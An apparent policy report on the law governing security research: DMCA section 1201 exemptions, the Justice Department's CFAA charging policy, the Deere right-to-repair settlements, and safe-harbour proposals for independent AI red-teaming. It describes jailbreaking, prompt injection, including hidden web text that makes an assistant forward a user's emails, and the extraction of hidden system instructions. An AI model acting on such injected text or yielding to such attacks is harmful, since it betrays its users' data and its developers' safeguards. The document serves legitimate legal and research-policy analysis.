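In the cycle that ended in 2018, the computer scientists Felten and Halderman asked the Librarian to remove several limits, including the list of permitted devices, the rule about lawfully acquired devices and the requirement of a "controlled environment". A supporting comment from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2018) described how participants at the DEF CON hacking conference had broken into voting equipment within 24 hours. They took remote control of a machine that Virginia had used until 2015, and could alter the ballot on the screen and the recorded votes. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan had written malicious software that obtained a home alarm system's PIN and could set off the fire alarm.

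Voting machines and home alarms were already on the permitted list, so these examples are better evidence that the research was worthwhile than that the list was restricting researchers. The Justice Department's computer crime section, whose lawyers prosecute hackers, wrote in support of much of the request, which helped the argument for removing the list.

The Librarian kept the requirement of lawful acquisition but extended the exemption to computer programs on any lawfully acquired device, and also allowed research on someone else's system with authorisation. She deleted the word "controlled" from the description of the research environment. Rapid7 (2018), a security company, explained that researchers had been unsure what counted as a controlled environment, and that the new wording would make it easier to test systems in live use. Researchers still had to take precautions, and Rapid7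 said that disabling a car on a highway remained out of the question.

The exemption kept one restriction from 2015: it applied only if the research broke no other law. A researcher who mistakenly violated the CFAA, or some minor statute, therefore also lost the exemption and could face two claims for one act. According to the Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, the Acting Register was not persuaded that this condition hindered good-faith research.

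Halderman and the Center returned in the next cycle with the ACM, an American computing society. Their case rested more on law than on new discoveries. They argued that researchers could not be sure they were obeying laws whose limits were unclear. In 2021 the Librarian replaced the condition with the present warning. A researcher who breaks another law is still liable under that law, but no longer loses the exemption because of it.

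Little of the early opposition to the exemption remains, and nobody opposed its renewal in 2024. According to the Federal Register, petitioners that year cited professors' work on voting machines, smartphones and devices used by the financial industry.

### Three attacks on cars

The best-known case illustrating the rule about place dates from July 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away. They studied a Jeep of their own and found that its entertainment unit accepted connections over a mobile phone network, and that by rewriting the software on one of the unit's chips they could send commands to the steering, brakes and transmission. To demonstrate this, they cut the transmission while a *Wired* journalist, who had agreed to take part, was driving on a highway in St Louis. Fiat Chrysler recalled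 1.4 million vehicles.

The exemption did not protect this work, because the Librarian adopted it three months later and researchers could not use it on cars until October 2016. Most of the work would qualify under today's text, because the researchers had the car lawfully, the program ran on it, and they were looking for a security flaw. The highway demonstration would be difficult to defend, because it exposed other drivers to a stalling car without their consent. The researchers could have made the same point on a closed track.

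Later researchers found it easier to reach cars through the companies that made them. In June 2024 Sam Curry and three colleagues discovered they could register as a dealer on a Kia website. Dealer access let them look up a car's owner and add themselves to the car's account without the owner noticing. With only a licence plate, they could locate, unlock or start the car within about thirty seconds. Kia fixed the flaw in August, and the researchers published their account in September.

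In November 2024, Curry and Shubham Shah similarly gained access to Subaru's systems through a website for employees. Its password reset page let them set a new password for any employee whose email address they could work out. They got past a second login check by removing it from the page in their own browser. They could then unlock and start cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see where a car had been over the previous year. They tested this on Curry's mother's car. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and the two researchers published their findings in January 2025.

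| What the researchers did | Where the program ran | Would today's exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Studied and rewrote the Jeep's software | On a car they held | Yes |
| Disabled the Jeep on a highway | On a car they held | Probably not, because of the danger to others |
| Gained a dealer's access at Kia | On the company's servers | Only with the company's authorisation |
| Reset a Subaru employee's password | On the company's servers | Only with the company's authorisation |
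| Unlocked a relative's Subaru to confirm the flaw | On the servers and the car | Not for the servers, and the car had no lock left to bypass |

The last row shows why owning the car did not help. The Subaru accepted the command because it came from the company's own system, so the researchers did not have to bypass any access control in the vehicle. The barriers they got past were on a server that neither they nor Curry's mother had acquired. The two kinds of research served the same purpose and exposed the same danger to drivers, but the exemption treats them differently because of where the software was running. An open-weight model on a researcher's own computer is roughly like the Jeep, and a hosted model is like the Kia and Subaru websites.

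### The Justice Department's charging policy

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and researchers have the most to fear from it when they test servers. In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to use the CFAA against good-faith security research. The department's *9-48.000*, a section of the manual that federal prosecutors follow, uses the definition of such research that the Register of Copyrights recommended in October 2021.

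The department's charging policy changes the exemption's definition in several ways. It concerns access to a computer rather than to a computer program, and it requires a "manner" rather than an "environment" designed to avoid harm. It does not mention copyright infringement. Most importantly, it adds "online services" to the devices and machines whose security the research may serve, and it omits the rule that researchers must acquire the device or have the operator's authorisation. The policy can therefore cover research like that on the Kia and Subaru websites, which falls outside the exemption.

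Under U.S. Department of Justice policy, a prosecutor "should decline prosecution" if the evidence shows that the defendant both carried out and intended good-faith security research. Before bringing any charge under the CFAA, prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section, and they must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they plan to go against its written recommendation. Calling something research is not enough to show good faith, and the department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* (2022) gives the example of someone who finds flaws in order to extort money from device owners.

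Another part of the policy may matter more to AI testers because it does not depend on the definition of research. The department will not charge someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public. A person who opens an account with a chatbot provider and asks questions that the terms forbid should therefore be safe from that charge, whether the questions concern security or racial bias. But if the provider later withdraws permission clearly, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands, the department will treat any further access as unauthorised.

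The policy is an instruction to the department's own lawyers, and under its own terms nobody can enforce it in court. A defendant charged despite the policy could not have the case dismissed on that ground. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws, and the department can change it without a public proceeding. Companies can still sue, because the policy has no effect on civil liability under the CFAA, as a commentary on JD Supra, a website for law firms' articles, pointed out when the policy appeared. The commentary also expressed doubt about how much the policy would change the department's practice, and the department said that it had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith security research.

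The policy was still in effect in 2026. A copy of the manual from May of that year has the same paragraph on good-faith research as the version issued on 19 May 2022, and lists May 2022 as the date of the last update. The department has moved the press release to an archive of material that may be out of date, but this did not change the policy.

It is unclear how much AI research the policy covers. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, said the department's language had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, but by January 2026 it had not received the guidance it wanted.

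### Security flaws and harmful outputs

Cohen's doubt comes from the phrase "security flaw or vulnerability", which neither the exemption nor the policy defines. Computer security conventionally means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and the Justice Department says its enforcement of the CFAA has the same three aims. Some failures of AI systems are clearly security flaws in this sense, such as when hidden text on a web page can make an AI assistant forward its user's private emails to a stranger.

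Other failures do not fit the exemption for security research. A model that ranks women below equally qualified men for a job is harmful, but the harm involves no attack or leaked information, and the model may be working exactly as its developer built it. Testing for this kind of failure is trustworthiness research.

Some cases fall between these two, and reasonable people could disagree about them. Suppose that a tester words a request in a way that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, despite its safety rules. This resembles an attack, since the tester has defeated a safeguard. But the tester has not entered anyone else's account or taken any protected data, and the person at risk is a third party who might be poisoned. Or suppose that a model answers an innocent question by repeating someone's home address from its training data. Confidential information has leaked, but nobody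 broke in to get it. Security researchers already see privacy as part of their work, and those who sought renewal of the exemption in 2024 said that their testing helped to protect it. In 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, asked for the definition to mention privacy flaws expressly, but the Librarian adopted text that does not.

The history of the wording favours a narrow reading. The academics who petitioned in 2015 asked to study "malfunctions, security flaws, or vulnerabilities", and the Foundation asked to research the "security or safety" of vehicles. The Librarian's definition of the permitted testing left out malfunctions and mentions safety only as a purpose that the results may serve, which suggests that an ordinary malfunction is not enough. However, the evidence before the Register included the car that accelerated unexpectedly, a fault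 that could kill without an attacker. This could be used to argue that an exemption granted partly on such evidence should cover research into all dangerous faults. The argument has some force, but a court that accepted it would have to restore "malfunctions", a word the Librarian did not adopt.

One reason to draw a new rule narrowly is that people can usually agree on whether a security flaw exists. A researcher shows that a stranger can unlock the car, and the company repeats the steps and fixes the flaw. Whether a model's answer is biased or harmful often depends on contested judgments, and a developer may reasonably deny that there is anything to fix. Another reason is that a broad rule could protect people with bad intentions. The FDA warned in 2015 that regulators would find it difficult to tell good-faith researchers from malicious ones. This is harder still when the test is to get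 a model to produce dangerous instructions, because someone who wants the instructions and someone checking whether the model will give them may type the same words.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the exemption already deals with a similar problem. A method of unlocking other people's cars is also dangerous if misused. The exemption addresses that danger by setting conditions on the research's purpose, the precautions taken and the use of the results, without excluding research into door locks. A rule for AI testing could do the same, though the conditions would need more care where the output itself is dangerous.

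The best argument for a broader definition is that testers often cannot know beforehand what sort of failure they will find. The same set of prompts may turn up a leak of private data, a racial slur and a recipe for a weapon. Under the present definition, research must be "solely" to find or correct security flaws. A team that sets out to test a model for both security and bias may therefore lose protection for the whole project, including the security work, which would have qualified alone. The team could run two separate projects, but only the security project would be exempt.

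Petitioners for a wider exemption would have to support each use with evidence in the triennial rulemaking, and the evidence so far has mostly concerned security. Still, the case for including at least the failures that endanger people is strong, because "safety" is already a proper use of the results under the exemption. Researchers who wanted protection for trustworthiness testing had good reason to ask the Copyright Office for new wording in 2024, because a generous reading of the old wording would have been a poor defence in court.

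## What these exemptions leave unprotected

The vehicle exemption lifts only one legal ban, the one on bypassing software locks. A farmer whose repair qualifies still has to find a way past the lock, because the exemption does not provide a tool or require the manufacturer to help. It also does not cancel the farmer's contracts.

### The ban on supplying tools

The Librarian of Congress's exemptions do not lift the anti-trafficking provisions, as Smith confirmed when testifying for the Copyright Office before a Senate committee in 2020. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) calls the result "a paradoxical system", in which people may use a circumvention tool but may not provide one to others.

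Suppose a combine harvester rejects a new sensor until someone enters the manufacturer's authorisation. Its owner may lawfully write a program to bypass the check. A neighbour with the same machine and the same fault may bypass it too, but the first farmer risks breaking the law by sharing the program, even for free. A company that sold the program to every owner of that model would run a greater risk, since wilful violation for profit is a crime. Each farmer must therefore repeat work that one engineer could have done for all of them. Read literally, the ban on sharing such tools also covers making them, although the exemption would permit very little if farmers could not make tools for their own use.

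Since 2018, the exemption has allowed other people to do the work for a vehicle's owner. Project DISCO's *Expanded DMCA Exemptions Enhance Competition and Innovation* welcomed this change as a help to independent repair shops. But the shops also need software tools, and few employ anyone who can write them.

Security researchers have a similar difficulty when they publish. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022), a paper on Google's system for locking streamed video, notes that the 2018 exemption in theory let researchers study such systems and publish their flaws, yet in November 2020 Google had repositories containing Widevine's secret keys removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. The takedown is limited evidence against the exemption, because anyone could use a published key to unlock films, and the exemption does not protect researchers who handle their findings in a way that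 facilitates infringement. Still, other researchers often need working code to check a result, and publishing that code may also give people a tool for breaking the lock.

### Other laws and contracts

The vehicle and security research exemptions, as printed in the Federal Register, both state that eligibility is "not a safe harbor from, or defense to, liability under other applicable laws". Suppose a researcher lawfully breaks the lock on a home camera, finds a password in its software and uses it to log in to the manufacturer's server. If the manufacturer sues under the CFAA, the researcher cannot use the exemption as a defense, because it applies only to the claim that the researcher broke the camera's lock.

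The clause's examples of other laws vary by exemption. In the exemption for patients who want data from their own medical devices, it lists health privacy law and Food and Drug Administration rules alongside the CFAA. The exemptions for repairing consumer and medical devices have no such clause, but this should make no difference, because the Librarian has no power to suspend other laws. The exemption for investigating whether a product infringes the copyright in free software still has a harsher rule, under which the investigator loses the exemption altogether if the circumvention violates any applicable law.

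The Librarian of Congress expressly declined to call this exemption a safe harbour, at least outside section 1201, which matters for AI testers who ask for a safe harbour modelled on it.

Contracts are a separate source of risk. MIT's *Vulnerability Disclosure Research Law SLIC*, a set of slides, warns researchers about software licences, terms of service and non-disclosure agreements, as well as state computer crime laws and export controls. A manufacturer that cannot sue under section 1201 might still sue a researcher for breaking a licence that forbids reverse engineering. The manufacturer might not win much, since the usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for loss, and a court may not find that an accurate report of a flaw caused any. The researcher would still have to pay for a defence, even if the claim was weak.

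Researchers are also unsure how much these terms protect them. According to an interview study described in Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, it "may not be certain how much legal weight those limits carry". The researchers interviewed had made their own rules to stay out of trouble. Some reported flaws through intermediaries, and others did not publish them at all.

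### The case against Deere

The vehicle exemption does not require manufacturers to provide manuals, parts or service software. The dispute over John Deere's tractors is the best evidence of how much this matters.

Farmers could start using the exemption in October 2016. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and a group of states sued Deere, alleging that it had unlawfully monopolised the repair market. According to the FTC, Deere made the only software capable of every electronic repair on its machines and had supplied it only to authorised dealers, so farmers still depended on dealers for many necessary repairs and lost time and money as a result. Deere replied that the suit was baseless and that it could not monopolise repair services because it did not directly provide them, as Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners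 will get the right to repair their own equipment*.

The parties settled on 8 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer owners, lessees and independent repairers the equivalent of what its dealers have. They will be able to clear fault codes, pair new electronic parts with a machine, restart a machine that has shut down because of an emissions fault, and search the troubleshooting advice that Deere's engineers write for dealers. Deere must offer each new repair tool to everyone once more than half of its dealer locations have it. It must also instruct dealers not to retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs. The order runs for ten years, and the court may extend it if Deere breaks the terms.

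Deere may charge for all this on "fair and reasonable terms". The order lists seven factors for judging a price, including what dealers pay, what the item costs Deere and what farmers can afford. None of them caps the price, but farmers can compare their price with the dealers'.

No copyright exemption can do what this order does. The order also makes the exemption unnecessary for most repairs to Deere's farm machines, because a farmer who uses Deere's own software has the copyright owner's authority and is not circumventing anything. However, some of Deere's machines have engines from another manufacturer, which the order calls "Company A", and Deere must seek that company's approval before releasing some of the tools for them. Farmers who want to modify a machine beyond its factory specifications, or who own another make, will still need the exemption.

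The order settles the case without Deere admitting or denying the allegations. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the court had let the case proceed without making the government fit its theory into a recognised type of antitrust violation. That was an early ruling, and no court decided whether withholding repair software was unlawful, so the case binds no other manufacturer. The order takes full legal effect only when the judge signs it, and the FTC's case page, which reports the settlement, lists the case as pending. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*, most of the tools were due immediately, but Deere has until 31 December 2026 to provide some, including reprogramming without an internet connection.

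Farmers had brought their own class action in 2022. Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Deere agreed to provide digital repair tools for ten years, again without any finding of wrongdoing. The company also agreed to pay $99 million to farmers who had paid its dealers for large equipment repairs since January 2018.

Whether that is a good settlement depends on how much one thinks the farmers lost. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report, based on a court document, that the money would cover 26% to 53% of the overcharges, compared with a typical 5% to 15%. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* calculates that about $79 million would remain after legal fees, or roughly $395 for each of 200,000 farmers. Willie Cade, a repair advocate, told the outlet that this was a small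 fraction of what they could win at trial. The two sets of figures are compatible. If $99 million is between 26% and 53% of the overcharges, the average farmer overpaid by roughly $900 to $1,900. But antitrust plaintiffs who win at trial receive three times their losses, and critics think the settlement leaves many losses out.

The judge gave this settlement preliminary approval in May 2026, but farmers are still contesting it. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reports that Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, filed an emergency request to suspend the deadlines. Wilson says the records for his farm and twelve other operations had missing invoices, duplicate entries and repairs charged to farmers after they had sold the machine. A hearing is scheduled for 4 December, and claims are due on 31 December unless the court changes the date. The FTC's order doesn't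 affect farmers' private claims.

Nobody has counted the farmers who relied on the exemption, so these cases do not show how much it achieved. Some farmers certainly broke the software locks on their own machines, as the report that Tsai quotes mentions. But if the FTC's allegations are even roughly right, most farmers still depended on the dealer for repairs after eight years of the exemption.

It is also too early to say how much access to the official tools will change. Tsai quotes a September 2026 *Wired* article saying that Deere's repair service for owners had about a thousand daily users after a year. The article called this a small number and suggested that many customers had not heard of the service. But most farmers don't need to diagnose a fault every day, so the number who use it over a year must be larger.

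### State laws that require access

Farm groups have also tried voluntary agreements. Deere signed memorandums promising to make parts and tools available, but 404 Media reports that the parts and tools were often unavailable, overpriced or worse than what dealers had, and that farmers had little or no way to enforce the promises. Some states have instead imposed legal duties on manufacturers. Colorado did so for farm equipment in 2023, and Maine's voters approved a measure for motor vehicles that November.

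*Automotive Right to Repair in Maine*, Collamore and Roberts's collection of documents for the state legislature, reproduces the right-to-repair measure as it appeared on the ballot. It requires carmakers to standardise their diagnostic systems and open them to owners and independent garages. Cars that send data wirelessly must have a platform through which the owner can let a garage read the data and, if a repair needs it, send commands to the car. An independent body, which carmakers may not control, manages access and security. Carmakers may exclude from this access the information needed to reset an immobiliser, the device that stops a thief from starting the engine, but if they do, they must release it through an established secure system.

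A state cannot change federal copyright law, but it can order the company that holds the key to share it.

| | Vehicle exemption | Deere order | Maine measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty | Nobody | Deere | Makers of vehicles sold in Maine |
| Repair tools | Owners must find or make their own | Deere must offer what dealers have | Makers must provide them |
| Changes beyond repair | Allowed if lawful | Not the purpose | Not the purpose |
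| Enforcement | None, as it is only a defence | The FTC and five states, through the court | The state's attorney general, and owners who sue |
| Duration | Three years, renewable | Ten years, extendable | No end date |

Under the Maine law, an owner or garage can claim $10,000 or three times their losses, whichever is greater, each time a carmaker unlawfully denies access to repair data. This gives carmakers a reason to answer requests, which the exemption does not. It also gives them a reason to fight the law, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation has challenged it in court.

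### Evidence on security research

Security researchers depend less on the manufacturer's help than repairers do, so permission alone may help them more. Nobody appears to have measured whether they did more research or faced fewer legal threats after the Librarian adopted the exemption in 2015.

Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) made the most relevant attempt to measure the legal pressure researchers feel, in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. They did so because the known cases of legal action were "inherently anecdotal". Their study came too early to show the effect of the exemption, since researchers had been able to use the exemption on most devices for only about a year. The Widevine paper cites a count of more than fifty court cases against research up to 2016, but gives no later figure for comparison. *Security Research Threats*,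 an online collection, records legal threats that have become public, so it leaves out people who gave in quietly and those who never started the work.

Even if legal threats against researchers clearly fell, it would be hard to attribute the fall to the exemption, because over the same period many companies invited outsiders to report flaws and the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the CFAA.

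Defenders of the exemptions can reply that a legal threat does harm even if it is rarely carried out, and that removing one is worthwhile without a statistic to prove it. Hewlett-Packard made such a threat in 2002, when it invoked the DMCA against SnoSoft, a group of security researchers. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* describes the permanent exemptions as largely inconsequential but counts people who take software apart among the most successful users of the temporary ones. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) finds that the law has gradually become more tolerable for research but lists the ban on sharing tools as a significant remaining problem. Users also keep asking for the exemptions. Software Freedom Conservancy announced in *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) that it had applied to renew all of those it had helped to win, while conceding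 that many people find the process tedious.

This testimony comes from people who favour the exemptions, but the evidence about prosecutors is firmer. The Justice Department's charging policy borrows the exemption's definition of research, so that wording now influences decisions under a law that the Librarian cannot change.

The claim that companies also changed is harder to support. *Security Research Threats* advises researchers that a company with a well-managed programme for reporting flaws will almost never take legal action against them. That may be true, but companies that welcome outside reports were probably already the least likely to sue.

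## What AI testers risk and the safe harbours proposed for them

Researchers who test AI models uninvited have mostly had trouble with account closures. An AI developer can close a researcher's account at any time, which ends the research if the developer hosts the model, whereas a carmaker cannot take back a car that a researcher has bought. Testers also worry about lawsuits and prosecution, and some of those worries have better legal grounds than others.

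### What developers' terms forbid

Anyone who opens an account with an AI developer accepts its terms of service, which include a usage policy listing forbidden uses. The developer enforces the policy itself, partly with software that monitors what users ask.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The policies list both among uses that endanger people, alongside weapons development and gambling, but define neither. They also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking". A researcher may therefore measure how well a model translates Portuguese, and perhaps how often it gives biased answers, but it is hard to tell where evaluation ends and unsolicited safety testing begins. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners for particular uses, and users can appeal against its decisions.

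Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document. It forbids users to make the company's model, Claude, produce harmful output "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its examples are jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's safety rules, and prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into material that the model reads. The policy allows security research on systems that researchers own or have permission to test. Researchers can therefore use Claude to look for security flaws in their own networks, but they still need Anthropic's permission to test Claude itself.

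Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation to warn a user or to slow, suspend or end the user's access. It also invites users to report biased or harmful answers, so a user may report a harmful answer found by chance but needs permission to look for one by jailbreaking.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had published by November 2025. All five had rules against abusing the platform, which often covered breaching a model's guardrails, and the researchers concluded that the terms would prohibit red-teaming. Google's rules took work to find because they were spread across several documents. A dispute with xAI would go to Texas and one with DeepSeek to Hangzhou. The study did not examine how often companies enforced their terms, and it suggests interviewing affected researchers as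 a next step.

*Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on evaluating health chatbots, lists automated controls such as rate limits, bot detection and CAPTCHA puzzles among the obstacles to testing a chatbot at scale through its website. Researchers can instead use the developer's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. But the website may add an account memory or extra safety filters that the API lacks, so a test through the API can miss behaviour that patients would see.

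### Recorded suspensions and feared lawsuits

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of what happens to testers who break these rules. The paper has twenty-three authors, most of them university researchers who had tested AI models themselves. They knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, and said Midjourney did it most. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether each suspension was unreasonable.

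The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus tested Midjourney's image generator and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

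Midjourney's terms also warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Anyone who tests whether an image generator copies protected films has to produce images that may infringe, so the threat could also apply to testers.

The paper reports no lawsuit by an AI developer against a good-faith tester. Its closest example comes from the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. When OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims in that suit, it argued that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence, but it did not sue the newspaper for hacking. The episode is still evidence of how a developer may describe adversarial prompting when the results embarrass it.

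A developer that wants to stop a tester has little reason to sue for breach of contract, because it would have to prove a loss and can instead close the account at no cost. Suspension is therefore the most likely consequence of uninvited testing. A contract claim is possible but improbable unless the tester has caused the company to lose money or a customer.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

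The CFAA worries testers more, because breaking it can be a crime. The act forbids people from exceeding their authorised access, and for years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms alone counted as doing so.

The Supreme Court largely answered that question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to use a police database only for police work, but he looked up a licence plate in it for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The Court compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down. Van Buren's bad motive did not put the database off limits.

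A tester with a valid account is allowed to send prompts to the model. On the reasoning in *Van Buren*, sending prompts that the terms forbid misuses permitted access, which is a matter for contract law. A year before *Van Buren*, a federal court in Washington reached a similar result in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by researchers who wanted to use fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. The court held that breaking the websites' terms in this way would not violate the CFAA.

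In a footnote to the ruling, however, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a contract can close off access to part of a computer or only a technical barrier can. A developer could also argue that a model's safeguards are a technical barrier and that a jailbreak breaks through it. The best answer is that a safeguard controls what the model writes, and a recipe the model composes on request was not stored in a closed part of the computer. That answer would not help a tester whose prompt retrieved another customer's conversation.

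Testers run a more definite risk once the developer has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is in a similar position, and may face liability under computer crime law as well as contract law.

Both prosecutors and companies can enforce the CFAA. The Justice Department's charging policy makes prosecution unlikely, at least for security research. A company can sue over a violation that costs it at least $5,000 within a year. The expense of investigating an incident can count towards that sum, although the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the act focuses on technological harm such as corrupted files.

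### Section 1201, trade secrets and illegal output

Section 1201 matters most to people who break encryption or a similar lock, for example to extract a model stored on a phone. The copyright owner can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges if the circumvention was wilful and for profit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that the section probably still prohibits such circumvention when the AI research has a purpose other than security. In 2024, the Copyright Office considered the separate question of whether a prompt alone can be circumvention.

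Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies enforce it by suing, and theft of trade secrets can also be a crime. A tester might come across the hidden instructions that a developer gives its model, or details of how the model was built. Federal law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, which gives an ordinary tester a good defence, but it does treat misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had posed as a medical professional and used prompts to extract its tool's hidden instructions. An academic who used their real name and had no rival product would be a much less attractive target. Invited testers may face more risk than uninvited ones, because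 they see more secrets and have usually signed an agreement to keep them.

The most serious risk for testers is producing illegal output. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess sexual images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones, and has no exception for research. Someone who tests whether an image generator will make such images commits a crime if it does. OpenAI reports this material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic reports it to the authorities, so a tester who produced it could expect the developer to report them. Testers therefore have good reason to fear prosecution, and this makes one of the worst failures of image generators among the hardest for outsiders to study. The risk is much smaller for text, most of which is legal to possess even when it is vile.

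### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed their safe harbour after comparing the policies of seven companies. All seven had a usage policy, but they differed in whether they gave testers any protection from it.

| Company | Protection for outside testers, early 2024 | Explained why it blocked a user? | Offered an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | No | Yes |
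| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy research, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
| Google | Nothing beyond security research | In part | No |
| Cohere | Allowed stress tests if testers reported harmful results, but made no legal promise | No | No |
| Inflection | None | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

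OpenAI added the words on academic safety research in January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper. This is the clearest sign that the proposal had a direct effect, though OpenAI gave up little by making the change. But OpenAI's current policy for all users bans unsolicited safety testing and has no such exception.

The researchers particularly objected to the clauses that let Meta and Anthropic decide who was acting in good faith. A promise not to sue gives testers little protection if the company can withdraw it by declaring that they had bad motives, and the testers who most need protection are those whose findings have annoyed the company.

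On 5 March 2024 the group published an open letter asking AI companies to adopt its proposal, and more than 350 people eventually signed it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's announcement, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, said that only a relatively small group of researchers, chosen by the companies, had legal authorisation to test models that millions of people were already using.

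### What companies and researchers would promise

The legal half of the proposal covers anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The model wording contains four commitments:

- The company will make no claim under the DMCA over circumvention of its protections.
- It will treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws.
- It will waive any of its terms that forbid the research, for the purposes of that research only.
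- If someone else sues the researcher, it will make known that the work was done in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues say this promise protects testers only from civil liability, because a company cannot stop a prosecutor. They may understate its value, since access that the company has authorised is hard to prosecute as unauthorised, and bypassing a lock with the copyright owner's authority is not circumvention. The promise would not help a tester who had produced illegal images, and for that problem they ask governments to issue guidance or change the law.

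In the technical half of the proposal, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts, and not to restrict research because it goes against the company's interests. It also offers independent review of access applications, a transparent appeal for anyone it suspends, and reinstatement if it finds that it has penalised good-faith research.

In return, researchers keep to the systems the company has opened for testing. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually ninety days, or for as long as publication would be illegal. They must not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If a test exposes other people's data, they must stop, report the exposure at once and delete their copies.

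These duties come from computer security, but they cover a wider range of research. The paper extends the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to include testing for any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids. A tester would no longer have to decide whether a racist answer or a poison recipe counts as a security flaw. However, each company's policy would then determine what its testers may study. A failure the company had not thought to prohibit, such as excessive flattery, might fall outside the paper's wording, although its stated aim is also to cover all system flaws.

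To help companies recognise researchers, the paper sketches a register in which researchers enter their affiliation, topic, timetable and the rules they expect to break. If a company's monitoring flags an account, staff would look for an entry, then check whether the institution is recognised, whether the violations match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the reporting rules. A researcher who is suspended anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within about thirty days. Universities and nonprofits could also approve their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

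This would work well for a university laboratory but badly for someone like Southen, an artist without an institution, whose suspension is the paper's main example. The company would be free to close the account of anyone who had not registered. An unaffiliated tester could look for a sponsor, but that would bring back some of the dependence on good connections that the paper's proposals are meant to remove.

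### Later proposals

The 2024 paper proposed that companies act voluntarily. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief by the same group and based on that paper, recommended that policymakers treat a safe harbour for good-faith research as a top priority.

The group then turned to how testers report the flaws they find. In 2024 it had reported that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and that the chance of getting a reply varied widely between companies. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a paper by thirty-four authors, including lawyers, security specialists and AI researchers. The paper called for common standards of protection for researchers and shared systems for reporting flaws and coordinating the response. Better reporting also makes a safe harbour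 easier to apply, because researchers can show good faith more easily when everyone agrees on how they should handle their results.

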